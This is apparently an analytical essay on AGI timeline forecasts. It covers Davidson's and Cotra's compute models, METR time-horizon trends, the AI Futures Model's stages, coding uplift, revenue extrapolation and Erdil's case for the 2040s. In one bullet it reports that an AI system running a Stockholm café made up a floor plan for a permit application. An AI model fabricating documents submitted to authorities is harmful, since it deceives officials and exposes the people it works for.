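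More research brings diminishing returns. In Davidson's model, doubling the research input to software produces 1.25 doublings in efficiency, so the input must grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.25), or about 1.74, for each doubling of efficiency. Steady progress therefore needs an ever larger research effort. Companies have so far supplied this by hiring people and buying chips, but in the model AI gradually supplies it instead. Better software raises the effective compute of the next AI system, which can then do more of the research and improve the software again. Investment also jumps at a point that Davidson calls "wake-up", when investors realise how much money advanced AI could make.

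According to the AI Futures Project, the model gave AGI in 2040 with Davidson's chosen settings. Alexander reports a median of 2043, ten years before the date he gives for Cotra. The median time from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them was three years.

The often-repeated date of 2030 comes from Crox's rerun of this model. Alexander describes the rerun as Davidson's model with Epoch's numbers, but faster growth explains only about half of the change. Faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which alone moved the date to 2032. Together, the two changes moved it to late 2028. He then built scenarios in which growth slows as training becomes more expensive, and his average across them was 2030.

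The lower requirement came from his judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He put those systems at roughly 10^27 effective FLOP and used Davidson's curve to estimate how much more effective compute AI would need to do all of the tasks. His evidence for the 2.5% figure included a test by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in which the best systems matched human researchers who had about four hours for each task. Crox acknowledged that the figure was hard to ground in data and thought anything from 1% to 10% was plausible.

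The forecast is not very sensitive to that share. Using 1% instead of 2.5% raises the requirement to about 5 × 10^32, which adds only a few months at recent growth rates. The shape of the curve matters more, because the last few percent of tasks could be much harder than the rest. Crox's conservative scenario widened the gap between 1% and 100% automation from six orders of magnitude to eight, slowed the growth of both hardware and algorithms, and reached full automation in about 2036. His aggressive scenario reached it by the end of 2026, which was clearly too early.

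The feedback from automated research brought Crox's central date forward by only a year or two. The date depends mostly on ordinary growth in spending, chips and algorithms. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly accelerate research can therefore still get a date around 2030 from this model if they accept the lower requirement.

Davidson considered it a significant weakness that he had set investment by hand instead of deriving it from companies' expected profits. Epoch AI's later model, GATE, treats investment as an economic decision and keeps the same basic loop between automation, research and effective compute. With its median parameters, GATE predicts AGI in 2034. The AI Futures Project gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s for Davidson's model with updated data.

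### How far the date depends on algorithms

The figure of 3x a year for algorithmic progress is uncertain because Epoch had few data points, combined results from different tests and could not separate better algorithms from better training data. Other current estimates are higher. One has a central value of 6x a year, with a range from 1x (no progress) to 50x, and another ranges from 16x to 60x.

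The table below applies these rates to the twelve-order example, with physical compute growing 3.6x a year throughout. The third column assumes the algorithmic rate has held since 2020. The last column assumes it was 3x until the end of 2026 and changes only then.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Crossing, same rate since 2020 | Crossing, new rate from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
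| 1x | 3.6x | 2042 | 2036 |
| 3x | 11x | 2032 | 2032 |
| 6x | 22x | 2029 | 2031 |
| 16x | 58x | 2027 | 2030 |
| 60x | 216x | 2025 | 2029 |

At 60x a year, developers would have passed the assumed requirement in 2025. They did not build AGI then, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. If algorithms have improved that fast since 2020, the largest training runs at the end of 2026 are worth about 10^39 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is more than Cotra's median for a brain-sized network that learns from feedback over months or years, so AGI would need more compute than most of her anchors suggested. Evidence of very fast past progress is therefore only partly a reason to expect AGI sooner, because it also means that developers have already used a great deal of effective compute without building AGI.

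The very high estimates may also measure a different quantity. A company can often reproduce last year's best results with much less compute by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. But this may do much less to reduce the compute needed for the next ability, which is what matters for forecasting AGI. Some other improvements work only for one family of models. Others grow with scale. For example, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, outperforms older designs at today's sizes but not at small ones, so no single multiplier describes the gain at every scale.

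The last column is more useful for someone forecasting now. Its dates run from 2029 to 2036, a much narrower range than in the previous column, because the example is already more than halfway to its requirement. For effective compute not to reach the requirement until 2040, its growth would have to fall from 10.7x to about 2.3x a year from 2027 onwards. Each tenfold increase in the requirement would delay the date by only about a year if growth continued at the measured rate.

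### Fixed growth rates and false precision

Marius Hobbhahn anticipated much of this in 2022. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he argued that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was too low, since language models seemed to be improving faster than the image classifiers she relied on. He also thought that an artificial network might need less compute than a brain, and he gave less weight to the anchors based on evolution and the genome.

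| Forecast | Time for algorithmic efficiency to double | Tenth percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 model | 2 to 3.5 years | 2032 | 2052 | 2085 |
| Hobbhahn's version | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 2025 | 2036 | 2052 |
| His aggressive version | 1 to 1.3 years | before 2025 | 2032 | 2038 |
| His own overall view | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 2028 | 2041 | 2058 |

Even his aggressive version assumed algorithms would improve too slowly, since a gain of 3x a year means a doubling about every seven and a half months. He also expected the price of computing to fall more slowly than Cotra did, but later withdrew that objection because he had overlooked the faster, less precise arithmetic that AI chips now use. By December 2023 his median was 2030 or earlier.

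Hobbhahn's criticism of the model's structure has held up better than his numbers. Cotra gave a probability distribution for the compute requirement but used single values for the rates of algorithmic progress and price decline. Hobbhahn thought these rates should also be distributions and should be able to change over time. Without those changes, the model was overconfident. His own overall forecast was wider than the one his version of the model produced, partly because he tried to add the missing uncertainty by hand.

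If Cotra had given a one in five chance to algorithms improving 3x a year, her probability of transformative AI by 2032 would have risen from about 10% to 17%. With her spending and price forecasts, that faster rate implies roughly a 45% chance by 2032, and 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 10% = 17%. Her median would have moved much less than her early tail. As Alexander points out, she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median, and a formal test of how the result varied with each input might have revealed the problem.

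Replacing the old fixed rate with the measured one makes the overconfidence worse. At 3.6x a year, each extra order of magnitude in the compute requirement adds 1.8 years, but at 10.7x it adds less than one year. If growth stays at 10.7x, the crossing date moves from 2058 to about 2035 for the long-horizon network, and from 2070 to about 2037 for the evolution anchor. Under Cotra's weights, transformative AI would then have roughly an 80% chance of arriving by 2038, even though there is no new evidence about how much compute it needs.

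That 80% depends on growth staying at 10.7x for another decade, but spending on one training run cannot multiply by 2.5 every year for that long. The distribution therefore has to include paths on which growth slows, and those paths restore the long late tail that the fixed rate removes. They affect the median less, because compute may already have covered much of the distance to the requirement by the time growth slows.

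### What training compute leaves out

OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Rough outside estimates are 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and more than 10^26 for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still more capable, which suggests that ability depends on more than training compute.

One reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers do this after a first stage in which the model learns to predict text. In early 2025, reinforcement learning typically used between 1% and 10% as much compute as the first stage, so developers could expand it without adding much to the total. If it takes up 1% of a training run's compute, using ten times as much raises the total by only 9%. If it takes up half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5.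 Some of the recent gains therefore came from expanding reinforcement learning while it was a small share of training compute, which developers can't keep doing indefinitely.

Models can also use more compute while answering a question, by reasoning for longer or trying several approaches. The training total excludes this inference compute, although the same model may solve a problem with a large inference budget and fail with a small one. This compute must also be paid for each time somebody uses the model. A system that matched human workers only with an enormous inference budget might meet a definition of AGI based on ability but not one that requires it to be cheaper than people.

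Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6x in a year, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6x. A forecast based only on the largest training run misses most of that growth.

Effective compute can accommodate all this if we count every unexplained improvement as algorithmic progress. GPT-5 then has more effective compute than GPT-4.5, despite having less physical compute. This is harmless when describing the past, but using it to forecast assumes that whatever produced the extra improvement will keep doing so at the same rate. The gains from expanding reinforcement learning from almost nothing are unlikely to continue at that rate.

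Training compute is still somewhat informative. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compared Epoch's compute estimates with METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, and found that models trained with ten times the compute could complete tasks about five times as long. Models trained with more compute also tended to be newer, so some of this gain came from better methods. Alexander notes that task lengths began to grow faster around 2024, when models started to reason at length before answering. He thinks the change was probably too small to matter much on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Even if it was worth two orders of magnitude, it would bring the date forward by only about two years at the measured rate of growth.

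The estimate of the compute requirement is weakened more, because Cotra's anchors gave the compute needed to train one brain-like model, and there is no agreed way to convert that into a mixture of text prediction, reinforcement learning and long reasoning at the time of use. The AI Futures Project infers how much effective compute is enough by extending the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, rather than by using the brain.

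## Forecasting from capability trends: the case for the next few years

In 2020, the brain was a reasonable guide to the compute requirement because AI systems could do so little useful work that their results gave few hints of how far they had to go. By December 2025, the AI Futures Project thought that measured performance had become better evidence than estimates of how many operations a neuron performs. Its forecasters look at how much performance has improved with each tenfold increase in compute, choose a level of performance that would amount to full automation of coding, and estimate how many more tenfold increases it would take to get there.

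Most benchmarks have a top score, so they can't be used to forecast progress beyond it. The forecasters chose METR's time horizon, which has no ceiling in principle because there is always a longer task. They also follow a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's series begins with models from 2019, so the rule supports extending it to the early 2030s but not to 2050.

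### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task an AI agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate. Length is measured by how long a human expert needs, not how long the AI takes. The original suite contained software and research tasks lasting from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

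Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR runs each model about eight times on every task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon would then be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

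Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, with signs of a faster pace in 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and used it to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models. An essay on the release, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

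The individual readings are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed in January that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the model before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had guessed the human time instead of measuring it. Once a model completes most of the suite, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to half. METR therefore calls readings above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. The interval for Opus 4.6 covers more than three and a half doublings, which is over a year of progress at the recent pace.

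*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 20 November 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about one working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The new suite includes much longer tasks, so it can measure longer horizons. But the human times for those tasks are again estimates, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), so the longest horizons on the chart are still the least reliable.

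### From a horizon to a date

Suppose that an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, and that the best models in spring 2026 managed about 3 hours. The calculation is

log2(2,000 / 3) ≈ 9.4 doublings, and 9.4 × 4 months ≈ 37 months,

which leads to the middle of 2029. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the same threshold would arrive in the autumn of 2031.

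This calculation assumes that horizons grow with calendar time, but the AI Futures forecasters tie them to effective compute. At the measured growth of 10.7x a year, effective compute would increase by about 3.2 orders of magnitude in 37 months, and that increase becomes the requirement for an Automated Coder. If growth in effective compute halves after two years, developers would need about 4.3 years to reach it instead of 3.1. If AI assistance doubles the speed of algorithmic progress from the start, they would need about 2.1 years.

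Both changes are likely to some degree. Eli Lifland gave an example of the first on the AI risk podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*). Anthropic had been at least tripling its research staff each year, and no company can keep that up into the 2030s. Investment and chip production face similar limits.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The model runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. In each one it follows a leading AI company through three stages.

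The company first automates coding. As effective compute grows, AI agents can complete longer tasks and take over more of the programming. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of the company's coding, though humans still choose what to work on.

The company then has to automate research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets it set up experiments faster, but each experiment still needs computing power, so faster coding alone eventually stops speeding up research. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI whose research taste equals that of the best human. How long the stage lasts depends mostly on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes fully automatic, and on how fast it improves after that.

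In the last stage, AI does all the research on AI. Each improvement produces a better AI researcher, but good ideas also become harder to find. In the December version, with Lifland's median settings and improvements in research taste alone, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got faster instead. Growth in compute adds to progress in every case, so the results range from superintelligence within months to a feedback loop that fades, leaving further progress dependent on more chips.

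The forecast date depends heavily on how a model treats early automation. The simpler of the two versions of the team's previous model, published with *AI 2027*, predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new model gave December 2031. Two of the five extra years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model had left out diminishing returns, so doubling the research effort doubled the pace of progress forever, and it also contained a bug. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, the need for experiment compute added another, and revised parameters accounted for the rest. The forecast moved five years mainly because the team corrected its equations, with little new evidence about AI, so it is sensible to allow for more corrections of that size.

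### Coding uplift and revenue

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in December that he would prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, but that no one had measured it regularly. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had enough rough figures to try this, and it gave the method more weight than extrapolating time horizons.

An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the forecasters assume exponential growth in the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x at the time, a doubling of (uplift − 1) every five months, and 20x for an Automated Coder:

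log2[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] = log2(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

which leads to May 2028. The threshold makes little difference here. The full model implies an uplift of 32x for an Automated Coder, and using that figure adds less than four months. The doubling time matters much more, since ten months instead of five would push the date to early 2030.

The full model has a component that estimates how much coding a mixed group of engineers and AI agents would get done at each level of effective compute. Today's uplift and its current growth rate are enough to determine that component's unknown parameters. The forecasters can then calculate the level of effective compute at which AI alone would get as much coding done as the human staff would without AI, so they don't choose a threshold directly.

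Their other new method uses revenue. The leading developer's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it had just built an Automated Coder, find the matching index score, and convert that into effective compute. This lets them account for a slowdown in chips, which would slow the index and revenue together. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for its customers. They expected revenue growth to fall from 10x a year, and used a rate of 5x to 7x. A further hundredfold increase in revenue would take two years at 10x and about two years and seven months at 6x.

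Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck by this and became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three forecasts and admit that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. The methods also share one forecast of effective compute, so if that growth stalls, all three dates will be too early.

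### Four forecasts in eleven months

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: late 2029 | Automated Coder: mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 | Automated Coder: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier than in April | slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: probably 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher: probably 2027 |

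Lifland's December forecast for the Automated Coder ran from mid-2027 at the tenth percentile to 2085 at the ninetieth, with a later median than the model's own. He went later partly because the more complex version of the previous model had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, and he had come to think his own intuitive guess of 2030 was closer. The model also assumes that progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and he worried that this might fail if developers run short of data and cannot rely on AI-generated data. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the ninetieth percentile is so late partly because compute and research staff grow more slowly in later years.

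In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5, after METR's revised suite and several new models showed faster growth. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings his Automated Coder forecast forward by about six months.

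The August update barely changed the dates. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast with that update, thought the model was overconfident. With his settings, it gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%.

The jump in November came mostly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by 1.7x. That is a much larger effect than speeding up individual engineers by 1.7x, because writing code faster doesn't shorten the experiments. In August, their model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at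 less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings.

They then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extrapolating the speed-up reported by staff gave mid-2028. Extrapolating Anthropic's record of the share of its research done by AI gave late 2027. A straight line through recent gains in research taste gave July or September 2027. The earliest date, February 2027, came from keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7x figure.

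The February date deserves the least trust. The model gave the observation behind it less than a 4% chance, so only the most extreme simulations matched. Those simulations are a good guide only if the model is correct and the observation was simply an unlikely outcome. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the model's prediction was off, and they called their analysis highly preliminary. When the simulations also had to match a smaller acceleration of 1.2x in May, they produced a later date.

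Other people who take short timelines seriously did not go as far. Mowshowitz put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and complained that people were updating on months of evidence they should have taken into account earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people who worry about AI takeover still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

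### Half the time is not good enough

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, objects that METR's headline chart is based on tasks that models complete only half the time. No company would replace its engineers with a system that unreliable. The AI Futures forecasters set their threshold on the 80% horizon instead. If METR's curve keeps the same shape as it moves, requiring higher reliability only delays when models reach the threshold. With β at 1, going from 50% to 80% takes two doublings of the horizon, or eight months at the recent pace. Going from 50% to 99% takes between six and seven doublings, or a little over two years.

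The curve may not keep its shape on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents completed actual research tasks on their own:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

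The last two rows are rough because they come from fitting METR's formula to just two success rates in each month. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly changed, because β fell from 1.0 to about 0.66. The agents became much better at long tasks but were still not dependable on short ones.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) makes the same complaint with a fuller analysis. Naam puts the 80% horizon at nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, the latter after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmark scores give 80% horizons 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Some of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may do the same job up to ten times as fast.

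A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so a constant gap would delay the forecasts by 20 months. Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which would be more damaging to the forecasts. At 80% success, the time horizon of OpenAI's models grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

Lifland told AXRP that if AI is really acquiring the skills needed for long projects, the curve of success rate against task length should eventually flatten, since those skills help most on the longest tasks. He had not yet seen this in METR's data. It does appear in OpenAI's figures, where the odds of success rose 3.6-fold on the longer tasks and 2.9-fold on the shorter ones. But an Automated Coder also has to stop failing at 15-minute tasks, or at least notice when it has failed, and the OpenAI figures are discouraging on that point. Researchers may also be giving their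 agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

Success rates also varied widely around the averages. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

### Which threshold, and what shape of curve

Nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without its engineers. Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. The next table repeats the earlier calculation for several thresholds, starting again from 3 hours. In one column the doubling time stays at four months, and in the other each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

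| 80% horizon required | Doublings | Years, constant doubling time | Years, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| One working year | 9.4 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Three working years | 11.0 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 working years | 16.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Longer than any task | unlimited | never | 3.3 |

Growth is superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. The time horizon then becomes infinite on a definite date, and the choice of threshold has little effect on the forecast date. If the doubling time is constant, the choice among plausible thresholds can shift that date by more than three years. Lifland's current model gives 90% weight to some form of superexponential growth, up from 45% in the earlier model, although each doubling can be as little as 1% shorter than the last.

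Lifland mainly argues that AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of every length. Its horizon will then be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. He also thinks that each further increase in task length requires fewer new skills. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires learning many separate things, but a system that can already manage a century-long project probably needs to learn little more to manage a five-century one.

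The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that METR's human times come from people who succeeded, which can understate an AI's ability. If one person in 10,000 can do a certain job in an hour, and an AI can do 30% of such jobs, its 50% horizon is under an hour even though it outperforms nearly everyone. Lifland agreed and said he would prefer to imagine a typical expert who always finishes eventually. Kokotajlo lists other flaws, including that the people who attempted the long tasks tended to be more skilled than those who attempted the short ones.

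These can be fixed, but the timing of the upturn is a harder problem. The argument shows that the curve must eventually bend upwards, but it would be just as sound if the bend came in 2050. Lifland calls the shape of the curve one of the method's two biggest limitations, along with the threshold. He set the shape mostly by his own judgment of how hard various jumps in task length would be, and gave some weight to fitting past data. When Kokotajlo recalculated his forecast in December without the upturn, his date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if horizons kept doubling every four months.

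Kokotajlo didn't regard the faster growth since 2024 as the start of the upturn. Other benchmarks had sped up too, and he thought the expansion of reinforcement learning was a more likely cause. Because that expansion cannot continue at the same rate, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate, a doubling time of 3.6 months, shows no sign of that slowdown so far.

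### Asking the engineers

The uplift method avoids most of these problems, because it concerns real work and the choice of threshold hardly affects the forecast. But it depends on how much AI is helping now, and estimates of that differ enormously. The table below holds fixed Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time and his threshold of 20x.

| Current uplift | Where the figure comes from | Months to 20x |
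|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's estimate, August 2026 | 21 |
| 4x | Average in an Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 |
| 12x | Highest answers in Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 4 |

METR thinks its figure is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. It also found in an earlier study that people systematically overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the October polls as very weak evidence, since employees answered them casually on the company's chat system. The same employees told METR that AI mostly assists their research and does little of it independently, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is a few months from replacing every engineer.

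Kokotajlo replies that the trend can be right even if every answer is inflated. Anthropic's surveys went from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If staff exaggerated that excess by the same factor both times, its doubling time is still correct. But the two surveys were of different kinds, which weakens the argument. The 1.25x was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4x was a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo did lengthen the doubling time from about two months in the raw figures to five, partly because colleagues thought progress felt slower.

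### From coding to everything else

The step from an Automated Coder to AGI has the least data behind it. Software is unusually easy for AI to learn because a computer can check whether a program works. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the AI safety group Redwood Research predicts 50% horizons of years or even decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It expects 90% horizons on these tasks to be more like hours or days.

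Judgement is harder to check. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Halstead cites a more hopeful preliminary study by P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste. But that study used tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't show whether the skill extends to choosing a research programme whose results take a year to appear.

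The forecasters expect automated research to find the methods AI still lacks for work other than coding, and they don't claim that success at coding carries over directly. These methods include better ways to learn from few examples or on the job, the areas where Kokotajlo thinks current AI is most plausibly limited. Their case for early AGI therefore depends on the later stages of their model, and they describe its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough. In December Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within three years. A commenter on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the Automated Coder slightly sooner than Lifland did but general expert-level AI slightly later.

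A slow final step from automated coding to AGI cannot easily explain a forecast with only a 10% chance of AGI by 2035. Even after lengthening his model's timelines, Halstead gave an 80% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035. Combining that figure with the 10% forecast would mean that an Automated Coder built by then has at most a one-in-eight chance of leading to AGI before the deadline, even though in many cases it would have had five years or more to do so. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2035 more likely thinks that full automation of coding is much further away than these trends suggest.

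## The case for the 2040s or later

Ege Erdil expects AI to eventually automate all work and cause explosive economic growth, but he thinks this will take decades. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, meaning every job that people can do from home. In a debate published by Epoch AI, where he had worked, a colleague described his forecast as the most conservative on the staff. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in spring 2025, he gave 2045 as the date for AI that can do "literally everything" a remote worker does. Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the automation company Mechanize with him, said his own date would be about five years earlier.

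Erdil still gave a 30% chance of full automation within ten years. The forecast discussed here gives 10% by 2035, although its median is five years earlier than his.

These figures predate the developments of 2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares repeated forecasts by the same people, and everyone in it who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

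### How many abilities are missing

Besiroglu counted about one major new AI ability every three years over the previous decade, or one for every three orders of magnitude of training compute. These abilities included playing complex games, using language fluently, and reasoning through maths and code. He thought AI might still need to stay coherent over long projects, act independently, and understand images and other media as people do. But he expected training compute to grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before its cost became a sizeable share of world output.

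Three missing abilities would take nine orders of magnitude at that rate. If compute grows 4.1x a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, the first 3.5 orders of magnitude take until about 2031. If growth then falls to 2x a year, the rest take another 18 years, until 2049. If only one ability is missing, the same arithmetic gives 2030. The date therefore depends on how many abilities are missing, and any particular count is hard to defend, because someone else could reasonably treat long projects and independent action as a single ability.

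The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that developers had added reasoning to language models with perhaps 1% more compute, so independent action might take just as little. Besiroglu replied that reasoning seemed to need so little compute only because of years of earlier work on models, data and chips. Patel answered that this work has now been done. Erdil was not convinced, because AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, had also looked like a foundation for general intelligence, and people who tried to extend it to maths had little success.

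Erdil also remarked that reasoning models knew more than any human but had never noticed an interesting link between two fields, even one that would only merit a popular magazine article. That is no longer true. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem in geometry, using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Rob Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives reasons to discount the result. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so few had looked for a disproof, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it spent on open problems to get this one success. Even so, the result is far more significant than the kind of link Erdil said was missing.

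Messy, open-ended work remains a weakness. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes several tests of it:

- In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. Models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and $10,000 a year later. The designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000.
- Andon Labs put an AI system in charge of a real café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no means of cooking them, and made up a floor plan for a permit application. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.
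- AA-Briefcase gives models a month's worth of office work with thousands of disorganised files. The best model completed everything in a task about 3% of the time.

The café's losses are weak evidence, since most new cafés fail, but few human managers would make its mistakes with the eggs and the floor plan. Wiblin concludes that AI has gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at such work. No existing measure shows whether AI's performance at this work is catching up with its performance on tidier tasks. So Erdil and Besiroglu were right about what was missing, but the tenfold gain on the vending machine took much less than three orders of magnitude of additional compute.

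### Extrapolating revenue

No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can take over, so Erdil prefers to extrapolate revenue. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home. The United States accounts for about a quarter of the world economy, which suggests a worldwide total of $30 trillion, but Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, would reach $20 trillion in annual revenue in seven or eight years if its percentage growth stayed constant, but would need about 250 years if it kept adding the same number of dollars each quarter.

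He rejects the second answer as far too pessimistic and chooses a middle path, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

Revenue has since grown quickly. In July 2026, Wiblin estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for combined annualized revenue of more than $200 billion by the end of the year. Their revenue had grown at a rate of 8x a year over the previous six months, doubling every four months. Erdil's threshold is also debatable, because AI companies will probably charge much less than the wages they replace. If they collect a tenth of those wages, full automation corresponds to $2 trillion in annual revenue. The table starts from $200 billion at the end of 2026.

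| First doubling takes | Growth rate after that | Reaches $20 trillion | Reaches $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | constant | 2033 | 2030 |
| 12 months | falls 30% per doubling | 2049 | 2032 |
| 4 months | constant | 2029 | 2028 |
| 4 months | falls 30% per doubling | 2034 | 2028 |

Erdil thought that almost any allowance for a slowdown would lead to a forecast of several decades. With these figures, the forecast is that long only if the threshold is high and growth starts slowing from a much lower rate than today's. Six months of extraordinary growth may be misleading, and revenue can rise a long way without AI replacing many workers. Besiroglu said that $100 billion in revenue at OpenAI would barely change his mind, but $500 billion would change it a lot.

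### Enough hardware to run the workers

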